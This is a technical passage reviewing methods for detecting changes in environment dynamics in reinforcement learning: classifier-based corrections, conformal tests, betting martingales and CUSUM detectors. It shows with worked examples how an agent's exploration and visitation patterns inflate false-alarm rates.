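*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) derives the correction for robots that practise in a simulator and then move to the real world, where the dynamics differ. The same algebra works if training replaces the simulator and deployment replaces the real world. As before, the label $D$ is 0 for a training transition and 1 for a deployment transition. One classifier estimates $D$ from $(s,a,s')$ and another from $(s,a)$ alone.

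Write $d_{\text{old}}(s,a)$ and $d_{\text{new}}(s,a)$ for the visitation in the two periods. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds for the first classifier are

$$\frac{P(D=1 \mid s,a,s')}{P(D=0 \mid s,a,s')} = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a)} \cdot \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{old}}(s,a)} \cdot \frac{P(D=1)}{P(D=0)} .$$

The correct odds for the second classifier are the product of the last two factors. Subtracting its log-odds from those of the first therefore cancels both the change in visitation and the relative sizes of the data sets:

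$$\ell(s,a,s') = \log P_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a) - \log P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a) .$$

Suppose a region accounts for 1% of training steps and 50% of deployment steps, and the engineers use the same number of transitions from each period. The visitation odds are then 50 to 1 in favor of deployment. The table shows what two perfect classifiers would output.

| Case | Odds from $(s,a)$ | Odds from $(s,a,s')$ | Ratio | $\ell$ |
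|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics unchanged | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| An outcome's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.8, and it occurs | 50 | 200 | 4 | 1.39 |
| The same change, but the outcome doesn't occur | 50 | 12.5 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| No training visits | infinite | infinite | undefined | undefined |

The third row shows that a single transition can be evidence against a change that really happened. The average of $\ell$ over new transitions is more reliable. Here it is $0.8 \times 1.39 - 0.2 \times 1.39 = 0.83$. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new dynamics from the old, which is positive whenever the two differ.

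Without the second classifier, every transition in the unchanged region would score $\log 50 = 3.9$, almost three times as much as the outcome that became more likely. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed the second classifier, their method performed considerably worse. They explain that a classifier may assign a transition to one period only because the agent visited that state or took that action more often in that period.

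The subtraction is sensitive to errors because it takes a small difference between two large numbers. If the first classifier gave odds of 100 in the unchanged region and the second gave 25, the ratio would be 4, the same as for the real change. The classifiers are especially likely to overfit when there are few new transitions. Eysenbach and colleagues add random noise to the classifiers' inputs to reduce overfitting, and their method did poorly with too little noise or too much.

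In area B, which has no training visits, both sets of odds should be infinite. Real networks output finite numbers, so $\ell$ would still have a value, but the data don't determine it. Engineers can ignore $\ell$ wherever the second classifier is almost certain that a transition is new.

If the old data instead cover a state and action but not the outcome that now follows, the second classifier's odds are finite while the first's are infinite, so $\ell$ is infinite. This happens when a robot bounces off a new obstacle in a familiar corridor, and it is the clearest possible sign of change for a detector. Eysenbach and colleagues exclude such cases from their theory because an agent can't practise something that never happens in the simulator, but their method still worked in a test with an obstacle of this kind.

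Both classifiers also need the action as an input. In one grid world, the researchers swapped the effects of "up" and "down" in one state and collected data with a policy that chose actions at random. Because the policy was random, the distribution of next states given only the current state was the same before and after the swap. An earlier method that left out the action succeeded in none of the trials, while the researchers' method succeeded in 80%. A detector that ignores actions would also have missed the change.

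### From transfer to diagnosis

Eysenbach and colleagues built the method to transfer a policy from a simulator to the real world. While the agent trains in the simulator, they add $\ell$ to its reward, which penalises transitions that are common in the simulator but unlikely in the real world. They didn't design the method to raise alarms, and they don't set a threshold or measure false alarms.

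One of their experiments shows how $\ell$ might behave in a monitor. A simulated arm had a joint that worked in the practice environment but not in the target environment. For the first 100,000 steps the agent trained without the correction, and $\ell$ fell steadily as the agent learned to rely on that joint. After they switched the correction on, $\ell$ rose and reached about zero after roughly a million steps, when the agent was using only movements that worked the same way in both environments. So $\ell$ can also be near zero when the dynamics have changed but the change is dormant because the agent's policy avoids it.

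*DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) applies the correction to fixed sets of recorded data. It defines a dynamics shift as any difference between the transition frequencies in a data set and the true probabilities. By that definition, finite data from a random environment almost always show a shift. For example, an outcome with a probability of 0.2 occurs exactly 20 times in 100 visits only about 10% of the time. *DARA* avoids this problem by assuming that the environment isn't random, but any detector in a noisy environment has to decide how large a difference counts as a shift.

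Two papers from 2026 develop the idea further. *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding* uses the two classifiers only to measure how far a bus simulator departs from logged operations, not to train the policy. It validates the classifiers on whole trajectories instead of randomly mixed steps. Neighbouring steps are often nearly identical, so a classifier can score well on randomly held-out steps by recognising the trajectory they came from.

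Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object to training one classifier for the whole state space, which is hard with little target data and can hide local differences. Their method has three steps:

1. It groups the target transitions into clusters with similar next states, assigns the source transitions to the same clusters, and discards those that lie far from all of them.
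2. In each cluster, it trains a classifier to tell source from target using only the state and action, and converts the output into an estimated divergence.
3. It keeps more source data from clusters with a small divergence.

Policies trained on the selected data scored 15.5% higher than the strongest competing methods when gravity or friction changed, 32.7% higher when the robot's body changed, and 29.3% higher under local disturbances.

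This local estimate would need another correction before it could serve as an alarm. Suppose a robot can enter a doorway from the left or the right and is equally likely to get through from either side. In training it came from the left 90% of the time, and now it does so 10% of the time. All these steps end in the doorway and fall into one cluster, where the old and new steps differ only in how often they start from each side. The dynamics haven't changed, but the estimated divergence is 1.76, about twice the 0.83 from the real change in the table. When the estimate is used to select data, such an error loses some useful transitions, but in a detector it would cause a false alarm.

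### Two-sample tests with a known error rate

Statisticians have developed tests that turn scores like $\ell$ into decisions with a chosen error rate. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, use the same ratio of ratios. They estimate it from two classifiers and rank each new transition's score among the scores of old ones. (Conformal methods, in general, judge how unusual an observation is by ranking it among others.) To correct for visitation, they give each transition a weight $w_i$ proportional to $d_{\text{new}}/d_{\text{old}}$ at its state and action. If higher scores suggest a change and there are no ties, the p-value of a new transition with score $z_{\text{new}}$ is

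$$p = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{1}\{z_i > z_{\text{new}}\} + u\, w_{\text{new}} ,$$

where the sum runs over the old transitions, all the weights including $w_{\text{new}}$ add up to 1, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the dynamics are unchanged and the weights are right, $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. This is true for any score, including the size of a residual.

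Suppose the engineers have 1,000 old transitions, 10 from the region above and 990 from elsewhere. The forward model is poor in the region, so every residual there is larger than any elsewhere. A new transition from the region has a residual in the middle of the regional ones, so five old residuals are larger. Without weights, its p-value is about $5.5/1{,}001$, or 0.5%, which looks like strong evidence of change. If each transition from the region instead has a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5, the p-value is $275/1{,}050$, or 26%, which is ordinary.

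After the correction, the ten old transitions from the region carry about as much total weight as the other 990, so the weighted sample is only about as informative as 40 equally weighted transitions.

Hu and Lei compute a p-value for each of $K$ new transitions, using a separate batch of old ones every time, and average the results. The average should be close to one half if nothing has changed. With 100 p-values and an error rate of 5%, the test reports a change when the average is below about 0.45. The test requires that:

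- the transitions are independent of one another
- each period visits every region that the other visits
- the error in the estimated visitation ratio shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{K}$
- the engineers fit the classifiers on different data from those they test

A poor estimate of the dynamics ratio causes missed changes but not false alarms. Errors in the visitation ratio matter much more because they make the weights wrong. In simulations with a nominal error rate of 5%, logistic regression and neural networks kept the actual rate close to 5%. Random forests failed to do so in every setting because they estimated the weights badly.

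Rarely visited regions remain difficult. Hu and Lei found batches of 10 old transitions reasonable in practice, but if only 1% of old transitions come from a region, about 90% of batches contain none from it. The new transition then has about 91% of the weight, and its p-value depends mostly on the random number $u$. In their simulations, they removed points with an estimated ratio above 100 or below 1/100 to keep the estimates stable. If the robot had visited B once in 10,000 training steps and now spent half its time there, the ratio would be 5,000, and this rule would remove every transition from B.

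Lee and colleagues propose a related test based on classifier accuracy. They reweight one sample so that its inputs match those of the other, then train a classifier to tell the samples apart. If the dynamics are unchanged, no classifier can have a weighted accuracy above one half. Otherwise, the best possible accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance between the matched samples. For a change of drift from 0 to 3 in area A, that is 93%. They suggest using about 80% of the data left after training the classifier to estimate the visitation ratio, and 20% for the test. They warn that very irregular ratios can make the test unreliable.

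*Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) extends Hu and Lei's test with weights that depend on both the old and the new input, whereas the original weights use only the ratio at the old input.

### Betting against an unchanged environment

These tests examine one batch of data once. A detector that repeats a 5% test on fresh data is more likely than not to have raised a false alarm after 14 rounds. Conformal test martingales avoid this by adding up evidence continuously. They treat the p-values as the outcomes of a game in which an imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. At each step the wealth changes to

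$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,\big[1 + \epsilon_t\,(p_t - 0.5)\big] ,$$

where the bettor chooses $\epsilon_t$ before seeing $p_t$. With $\epsilon_t = -1$ the bet is on a small p-value, so a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45 and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55.

If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and uniform, and no strategy makes a profit on average. A process with this property is called a martingale. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits how lucky the bettor can get:

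$$P(M_t \ge c \ \text{for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c} .$$

A detector that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In area A, after the drift changes from 0 to 3, the p-values of the absolute residuals average about 0.03. A bettor who always bets on small values would reach 100 in about a dozen steps. But the unchanged area B produces the same residuals, so p-values that ignore visitation would trigger an alarm there just as quickly.

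Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, removes the effect of visitation without estimating a ratio. In its example, patients have a cold, flu or Covid-19, and the test should react if a disease starts to cause different symptoms but not if it becomes more common. The test computes each patient's p-value by ranking that patient among patients with the same disease, so the number of patients with each disease doesn't matter. For a robot with a limited number of state-action cells, the cell corresponds to the disease and the next state to the symptoms. The test then ranks each next state among earlier next states from the same cell.

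Vovk's method also separates the evidence into two parts. A second martingale uses only the labels, and the product of the two is a valid martingale against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Vovk tested this on 9,298 images of handwritten digits in their original order. The martingale for changes in how each digit looks reached about $10^{10}$, with most of the growth in the last 2,007 images, which had originally been a separate test set. The martingale for changes in how often each digit occurs ended above $10^{18}$. The product did far better than the best earlier martingale on the same data.

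The method needs a finite set of labels and a history for each one. In B, it could detect a change during deployment but not one that happened before the robot's first visit.

### Weighted martingales in WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines betting with weighted p-values, which lets it handle continuous inputs. It uses two martingales to monitor a model that predicts an output $Y$ from an input $X$. One uses only the inputs and measures whether they differ from earlier ones. The other bets on p-values computed from the model's prediction errors. These p-values use equal weights at first. When the input martingale passes a set level, a classifier starts estimating the ratio of new to old input densities, and the p-values use that ratio as weights from then on.

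Prinster and colleagues illustrate three scenarios with a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis from their age:

| Scenario | Example | Input martingale | Weighted martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild input shift | More young adults, a group the training data cover well | Rises | Adapts, with no alarm |
| Extreme input shift | Patients much older than those in training | Rises | Raises an alarm |
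| Concept shift | A new microbe that is especially severe in children | Stays low | Raises an alarm |

For the robot, these correspond to spending more time in a familiar part of A, entering B, and encountering changed drift in A. The 1% limit on false alarms applies to the joint hypothesis that the relation between $X$ and $Y$ is unchanged and the estimated ratio is correct. A classifier failure can therefore cause an alarm even when the relation is unchanged. In one synthetic test, logistic regression could not separate the old inputs from the new ones, and the weighted martingale raised an alarm. When a neural network replaced logistic regression, the system adapted to the same shift without raising an alarm.

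The system is also more likely to raise an alarm where old data are scarce. If a new point carries at least as much weight as the allowed miss rate of the model's prediction intervals, say 10%, a valid interval must include every possible output. Prinster and colleagues consider such an interval useless and penalise it by setting $u$ to 0, which lowers the p-value. In B, the new point carries nearly all the weight, so its p-value would be close to 0 at every step. The wealth would grow by up to 50% per step even though the dynamics are the same, and the input martingale would then indicate an extreme input shift as the cause. Prinster and colleagues treat this as a harm worth reporting, but not every operator would.

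In experiments, they monitored neural networks on three tables of real data and on images. To create the mild shift in the medical spending data, they changed the mix of patients after 500 of 3,000 observations. The model's intervals stayed as reliable as intended. An ordinary, unweighted martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not.

The next table gives the average number of observations between a concept shift and the alarm over 200 runs. The comparison method tracks how often the model's prediction intervals miss and has the same 1% limit on false alarms.

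| Data | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Tracking missed intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weighted martingale detected real changes about as quickly as the ordinary one and more than three times as fast as tracking missed intervals. On photographs with altered brightness, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm for a very mild change, while the weighted one raised an alarm only when the change was severe.

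Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm is strict, so Prinster and colleagues also offer a version that controls the average time between false alarms. In their tests they set this time to 20,000 observations, the length of 40 full LunarLander episodes in Mittag and colleagues' set-up. This version reduced the detection delay on the medical data from 116 observations to 102.

### The missing assumption

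In the first four versions of the paper, Prinster and colleagues stated the main theorem too generally. They claimed that weighted p-values are independent for any distribution of the data, as long as the weights are exact. The fifth version adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which means that each observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. They found the gap while using Claude Opus 5, an AI model, to review the theory.

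They prove that some such condition is necessary with a sequence of three zeros and ones. The first two are fair coin flips. The third is 1 if the first two were 0 and then 1, 0 if they were 1 and then 0, and another fair flip otherwise. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but when the second p-value is below one half, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who notices this and bets on a small third p-value gains 8.3% on average, although the data follow the assumed distribution exactly. The bound of $1/c$ then no longer holds.

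Their experiments are unaffected because they assume independent observations, for which the condition always holds.

A smaller gap is that the system, to save computation, stops adding to its comparison set once it starts to adapt. It then computes every later p-value by ranking new residuals against the same old ones, so any error from that set affects them all. The guarantee therefore also requires a set large enough to represent the old distribution accurately. Ten old residuals are far too few. On average, one new residual in 11 is larger than all ten, but in about one such set in nine, the ten are so small that more than 20% of new residuals exceed them all.

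### When the samples are steps of one trajectory

A robot's steps are not independent samples, and its policy chooses each action in response to what has happened so far.

Some of the theory still holds, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. If engineers knew the old dynamics exactly, they could calculate a p-value for how extreme each outcome was under $P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a)$. Without a change, these p-values would be independent and uniform no matter how the agent chose its actions. Problems arise because engineers have only samples from the old dynamics and must estimate the visitation.

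An agent may choose where to go based on earlier outcomes, which can bias the ranking of a new outcome when there are only a few others to compare it with. Suppose the outcomes in a cell are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent returns for a second visit only if the first outcome was above 0.9. The second outcome is then lower than the first 95% of the time, compared with 50% in a fair ranking. Its p-value averages 0.725, and a bet that the p-value will be large gains 22.5% on average even though the dynamics haven't changed. If the cell already had 10,000 old outcomes, one extreme value would hardly affect the ranking.

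Vovk's method allows labels that are far from independent, and the paper gives the example of handwritten text, where "u" almost always follows "q". The example doesn't directly apply to a robot, because a robot's displacement helps determine its next state, while the way a person writes one character doesn't determine which character comes next.

Trajectories generally violate bag sufficiency, because the robot's next position depends on which step came last. The exact weights don't solve this, because they depend on the probability of every possible order of the observations, and a trajectory through continuous space normally fits together in only one order. All the weight then falls on the newest step, so its p-value is the random number $u$ and contains no evidence about the dynamics.

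In *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, Nair and Janson (2023) develop tests for data in which each action depends on earlier results. They point out that ordinary randomization tests assume little about single observations but a lot about how observations depend on one another. One of their tests checks whether an outcome depends on time as well as on the action, and they suggest mobile health as an application.

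A long stay in one place gives many steps but little information about how often the agent goes there. If the robot enters B once and stays for 250 of an episode's 500 steps, the estimate that it spends half its time there is based on a single crossing, and it may not enter B at all in the next episode. A classifier that treats those steps as 250 independent samples will be too confident in its visitation ratio, and the correction depends on that ratio.

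Engineers could treat whole episodes as the samples, since episodes that start afresh under a fixed policy are independent. But if the policy has changed, the weights become extreme, because each episode's weight is the product of the ratios $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$ over all its steps. If the new policy were only 10% more likely to take each of 500 recorded actions, the weight would be about $5 \times 10^{20}$, so a single old episode could outweigh all the others.

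**Inputs that depend on the outcomes.** WATCH diagnoses a concept shift when the weighted martingale raises an alarm and the input martingale stays low. A new microbe may not change the ages of a hospital's patients, but a change in a robot's dynamics usually changes the states it reaches. In the earlier example of the wind that blows the robot from A into B, both martingales would rise, and WATCH would report an extreme input shift even though the dynamics in A had changed. The order of the alarms could reveal the change in dynamics if the robot stayed in A long enough. But if it left after two steps, the bettor's wealth would be at most 2.25, well below the 100 needed for an alarm.

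## False alarms when the agent explores

An alarm rule that works well for one policy can raise many false alarms under another, even if the environment never changes. The robot's detector raises a false alarm on 0.27% of steps in area A and on half of the steps in the unchanged area B. The number of false alarms therefore depends on how the robot divides its time between the two areas.

### Visitation and the false-alarm rate

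Divide the state-action pairs into regions, and let $d_\pi(g)$ be the share of steps that a policy $\pi$ spends in region $g$. Let $\alpha_g$ be the share of those steps on which the detector raises an alarm while the dynamics are unchanged. The overall false-alarm rate is

$$F(\pi) = \sum_g d_\pi(g)\,\alpha_g .$$

The threshold affects the rates $\alpha_g$, and the policy determines the weights. When engineers set the threshold at a percentile of held-out scores, they fix this sum only for the policy that produced those scores. Another policy weights the regions differently, so its false-alarm rate can be higher or lower. The rate is guaranteed to stay the same only if $\alpha_g$ is equal in every region. Normalising the residuals can make the regional rates more nearly equal.

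If the robot spends 10% of its time in B, the false-alarm rate is $0.9 \times 0.27\% + 0.1 \times 50\%$, or about 5.2%. That is 52 false alarms per 1,000 steps instead of 2.7. The original rate doubles if the robot spends just over 0.5% of its time in B.

The extra false alarms also make any given alarm less likely to indicate a real change. Suppose that a real change, such as an occasional wind in A, affects 1% of steps and triggers an alarm in half of them. That gives 50 true alarms in 10,000 steps. If the robot spends the other 9,900 steps in A, it has about 27 false alarms, so 65% of all alarms are true. If it spends a tenth of those 9,900 steps in B, it has about 519 false alarms, and only 9% of all alarms are true.

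| Share of unchanged steps in B | False alarms per 1,000 unchanged steps | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7 | 65% |
| 1% | 7.7 | 40% |
| 10% | 52 | 9% |
| 50% | 251 | 2% |

Raising the threshold would not help the robot that spends 10% of its time in B, because residuals in B have the same distribution as in the changed A. The robot takes 990 steps in B for every 100 steps under the real change, so at most 100 in 1,090 alarms, or 9%, can be true at any threshold.

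### From random actions to unfamiliar places

The simplest exploration method, $\epsilon$-greedy, takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise the action that currently looks best. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) also describes a variant, $\epsilon z$-greedy, that repeats each exploratory action for a random number of steps.

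The difference matters for false alarms because single random steps rarely take an agent far. Suppose the robot reaches B only by moving north five times in a row, which its trained policy never does, and a random action is "north" a quarter of the time. With $\epsilon = 5\%$, the chance that such a sequence starts at a given step is $(0.05/4)^5$, or about 3 in 10 billion. Raising $\epsilon$ to 50% increases the chance to only about 3 in 100,000. If $\epsilon$ stays at 5% but the robot repeats each exploratory action, and half of the repeats last at least five steps, the chance is about 1 in 160. The exploration rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect.

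No published study seems to vary the exploration rate, keep the dynamics fixed and measure how often a forward-model detector raises false alarms. Mittag and colleagues used a set-up close to the one needed. They calibrated a separate threshold for each policy and evaluated their detectors with a fixed amount of exploration, 5% random actions for agents with discrete actions. On new clean episodes, the average alarm rates of their fifteen detectors ranged from 4.2% to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%. The formula predicts this when the visitation stays the same, but the result doesn't show what would happen at 20% random actions.

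*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts alarms before a known change, while a group of agents is still learning and their policies are changing but the environment is not. Settings that detected the change earlier also produced substantially more alarms before it. The delay in detecting a change in the reward function varied widely between training runs, which the paper takes as a sign that detection depends on how the agents' training goes. These results fit the formula, but they don't separate the effect of exploration from that of learning.

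Researchers could easily test this in a simulator by taking a calibrated detector, raising the share of random actions in steps, and counting the alarms in each region. Until someone does this, the size of the effect in real systems is unknown. Exploration could even reduce false alarms for a robot whose random actions keep it near its starting point, if its model predicts especially well there.

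### Cumulative sums and long visits

A robot that enters an unfamiliar place usually stays there for several steps, since each step begins where the last one ended. These consecutive unfamiliar steps have a large effect on a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up evidence over time, but they don't change the average false alarm rate of a detector that judges each step separately.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, use a CUSUM to decide when an agent needs a new model. Their agent keeps a separate ensemble of forward models for each set of dynamics, or "context", that it has met. At each step it compares how well the current model and an alternative explain the outcome:

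$$L_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{alt}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{p_{\text{current}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\, W_{t-1} + L_t) .$$

(The full method also predicts the reward.) The agent switches models when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The alternative may be a model from an earlier context or a hypothetical new one, whose prediction misses the actual outcome by $\delta$ standard deviations. With a single coordinate and a predicted variance $\sigma^2$, the comparison with a new context reduces to

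$$L_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r_t^2}{\sigma^2} - \delta^2\right).$$

The squared residual averages 1 in A and 10 in B, so with $\delta = 2$ and the robot's $\sigma = 1$, $L_t$ averages −1.5 in A and +3 in B. If every tenth step is in B, the total changes by $3 - 9 \times 1.5 = -10.5$ over ten steps, so it keeps falling back to zero. If the robot instead spends 50 steps in B and the next 450 in A, it spends the same share of its time in B, but the total grows by about 150 during the visit. With Alegre and colleagues' threshold of 100, the detector raises a false alarm about 33 steps into the visit.

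Their guarantee against false alarms does not apply in B, because the proof assumes that the agent has the true distribution for the current context, and in B its model is wrong. If the assumption held, false alarms would be almost impossible at this threshold. They define the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average time to the first false alarm, and setting $h = |\log \alpha|$ keeps that rate below $\alpha$. A threshold of 100 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of roughly $10^{-43}$.

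Because the agent only has estimates, Alegre and colleagues start the CUSUM after a warm-up period in each context, and use ensemble disagreement to decide how long the warm-up lasts. But if the robot spends the warm-up in A, low disagreement there does not prevent false alarms in B. Disagreement also adds to the predicted variance, so if $\sigma^2$ rose to 10 in B, $L_t$ would average −1.5 there and the total would stay low. The agent also keeps retraining its model, and might learn the drift in B before the total reaches 100. Neither safeguard helps if the ensemble members agree on a wrong prediction and the next update comes too late.

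A false alarm does less harm to this agent than to a robot that has to stop. The agent would start a second model for B and switch back to the first after returning to A. It would end up with a model for each place and a record of two contexts, even though the environment never changed. The same mistake would do more harm to agents that discard old data or call for help after an alarm.

### Two modes of error in ordinary traffic

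In driving data, clean prediction errors come in distinct levels. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) studies models that predict where nearby vehicles will go. These models don't take the monitored car's actions as input, but they produce the same kind of error sequence as a forward model. Guo and Su used two predictors of different design, with data from highways in the United States, mixed city traffic in Boston and Singapore, and dense traffic in Beijing.

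The study modeled the errors with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved mode switches at random and each mode has its own distribution of errors. Two modes fit best for both predictors in all three data sets. Errors were low in routine traffic and high during complex interactions, such as sudden braking or another car cutting in. A detector that assumes a single steady level of error can mistake an ordinary switch to the high mode for a changed environment.

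The table gives their estimates of how likely the mode is to switch at each step. The last column assumes that switches in both directions are equally likely.

| Scene | Chance of a switch per step | Average stay in a mode |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, cars following one another | 0.15 | 6.7 steps |
| Highway, stop-and-go traffic | 0.32 | 3.1 steps |
| Intersection with traffic lights | 0.50 | 2.0 steps |
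| Merging from an on-ramp | 0.55 | 1.8 steps |
| Roundabout without traffic lights | 0.87 | 1.1 steps |
| Area with many pedestrians | 0.91 | 1.1 steps |

Guo and Su say that the high-error mode lasts for several steps. Their highway figures support this, but in the busiest places the mode changes almost every step. Long visits to this mode should therefore cause the most trouble on highways, where a CUSUM can accumulate a run of high errors before traffic returns to normal.

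Their own detector treats the switching as part of normal driving. It groups prediction errors into blocks of 50 and uses pairs of consecutive errors, which show how large the errors are and how often they jump between levels. It then measures how far each block's pairs are from those in clean data, and adds up these distances in a CUSUM. They tested it on vehicle paths shifted by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction error. Its AUROC was 0.93 on the highway data, 0.89 on mixed city traffic and 0.84 on dense traffic, compared with 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69 for an ordinary CUSUM.

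This handles routine switching as long as the routine stays the same. Guo and Su count a change in the switching pattern as a shift that should raise an alarm. If a car that has only driven on highways starts taking routes through roundabouts, its chance of a switch could rise from 0.15 to 0.87 even though traffic behaves the same as before in both places. In the two-area example, their method could learn that the robot normally spends 10% of its time in B, but a rise to 50% would still look like a changed environment.

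### Agents that seek out prediction errors

Some agents explore by looking for outcomes they can't predict. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) rewards an agent with the error of its own forward model, measured on features of the observation that help to identify the agent's actions. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) writes the reward as

$$-\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big),$$

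where $x_t$ is the observation and $\phi$ turns it into a list of features. This has the same form as the negative log-likelihood score of a forward-model detector. In practice, that study used the squared prediction error, which is another common score. An agent that maximises this reward is looking for exactly the transitions on which such a detector raises alarms.

The robot's reward would average 1 per step in A and 10 in B. A curious robot would move to B and stay there, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.27% to 50%. The reward in the noisy area C is also 10 per step, and the false-alarm rate there is 34%.

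The model behind the curiosity reward normally trains on new data, so its error in B soon shrinks and the robot leaves for the next gap in its experience. The detector's model is frozen, so it still predicts 0 in B and may be just as wrong in the next gap. The robot therefore keeps moving to new places that cause false alarms.

Noise never becomes predictable, so a curious robot may stay in C indefinitely, like Burda and colleagues' agent in front of a television showing static. To prevent this, *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) suggests turning the error into a "potential", so that the agent earns reward when the error rises and loses reward when it falls. Apart from discounting, a robot that entered and left C would gain no reward overall, and staying there would earn it nothing extra.

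If the robot explores B before engineers fit the forward model, its visits become training data, and four visits are enough to cut the false-alarm rate there to under 1%. If it makes those visits after calibration instead, they produce false alarms.

### Models that leave out the action

Exploration can also cause false alarms in familiar places if the detector ignores the agent's actions. A model that predicts the next state from the current state alone learns an average over the policy's choices:

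$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a) .$$

As with Danesh and Fern's main model, a new policy can therefore look like new dynamics.

Suppose the robot in area A has two actions, "forward" and "backward", which move it by +2 and −2 on average, with the usual noise. In training it went backward on 5% of steps. A model that receives the action predicts both movements correctly. A model without the action predicts the overall average, +1.8, and misses by about 3.8 on every backward step. It needs a threshold of about 5.4 to match the first model's false-alarm rate at a threshold of 3.

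| | Model with the action | Model without the action |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3 | 5.4 |
| False alarms, 5% backward steps | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| False alarms, 50% backward steps | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| Alarms after a real change of +3 in the drift, 5% backward steps | 50% | 1.3% |

Leaving out the action makes the false-alarm rate ten times as high under the new policy. It also hides the real change, because the model's normal range must then be wide enough to cover both forward and backward steps.

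Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, train a detector to learn which next states follow each state under a fixed policy, without using the action as an input. They set its threshold on further runs of the same policy. Because the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the action would add no information while the policy stays fixed. If the agent later starts to explore, the model and the threshold still describe its old behaviour.

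Mittag and colleagues compared versions of their detector with and without the action. Including it raised the AUROC by only 0.010 and shortened the detection delay by about six steps. They attribute the small gain to the policies, which were almost deterministic, with only a little exploration noise, and suggest the gain might be larger with more varied actions. They did not test this because it would have required new policies and a new selection of anomaly strengths.

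Some detectors ignore the state and monitor only the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) does this with a CUSUM, because tracking changes in the full dynamics becomes impractical when there are many states. The agent first learns a good policy and then records its usual reward. If it later starts to explore again, its reward will probably fall, and the detector may flag the fall as a change in the environment.

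Giving the model the action prevents false alarms only if the log records the action the agent actually took. If the software logs the policy's choice and then adds random exploration, the log can contain "forward" when the agent moved backward. The training data must also include the action taken in similar states.

### Alarms that stop the agent from learning

The response to an alarm affects which data the agent collects next. Suppose the operator sends the robot back to A at every alarm, which in B happens after an average of two steps. If the engineers also discard the data from these visits as suspect, the model still has no training data from B, and the next visit ends the same way. If they kept the data, two visits would typically supply the four transitions needed to remove most of the false alarms.

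Keeping the data has a cost too, because the retrained model will treat any change in B from before the first visit as normal.

If an alarm ends the episode or lowers the reward, a robot that is still training will learn to stay out of B. The overall false-alarm rate then falls back to 0.27%, so the detector seems to have improved even though its model of B is as bad as before.

An agent that avoids a place also can't notice changes there. In an early study that Amin and colleagues describe, Sutton found in 1990 that agents in changing mazes had to take some apparently inferior actions to learn efficiently, even though this could cost them reward in the short run. Chen and colleagues express the effect on detection in a formula. If the detector has the exact dynamics before and after the change, and engineers want an average of $\gamma$ steps between false alarms, the average delay is approximately

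$$\frac{\log \gamma}{I} ,$$

where $I$ is the average evidence per step that the change produces. The evidence depends on the policy. A change of 3 in the robot's drift yields 4.5 units per step in the changed area and none elsewhere. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the delay is about 2 steps if the robot is always in the changed area, about 200 if it spends 1% of its time there, and infinite if it never goes.

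The policy that earns the most reward is not always the best one for detecting a change. In an inventory problem, Chen and colleagues found that a shop would detect a change in demand fastest by keeping its stock full at all times, regardless of cost. An earlier method by Banerjee, Liu and How uses two thresholds to limit how much reward the agent gives up. The agent follows its usual policy until the evidence of a change passes the lower threshold, then switches to actions that reveal more, and declares a change only when the evidence passes the higher one.

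### How much exploration detection needs

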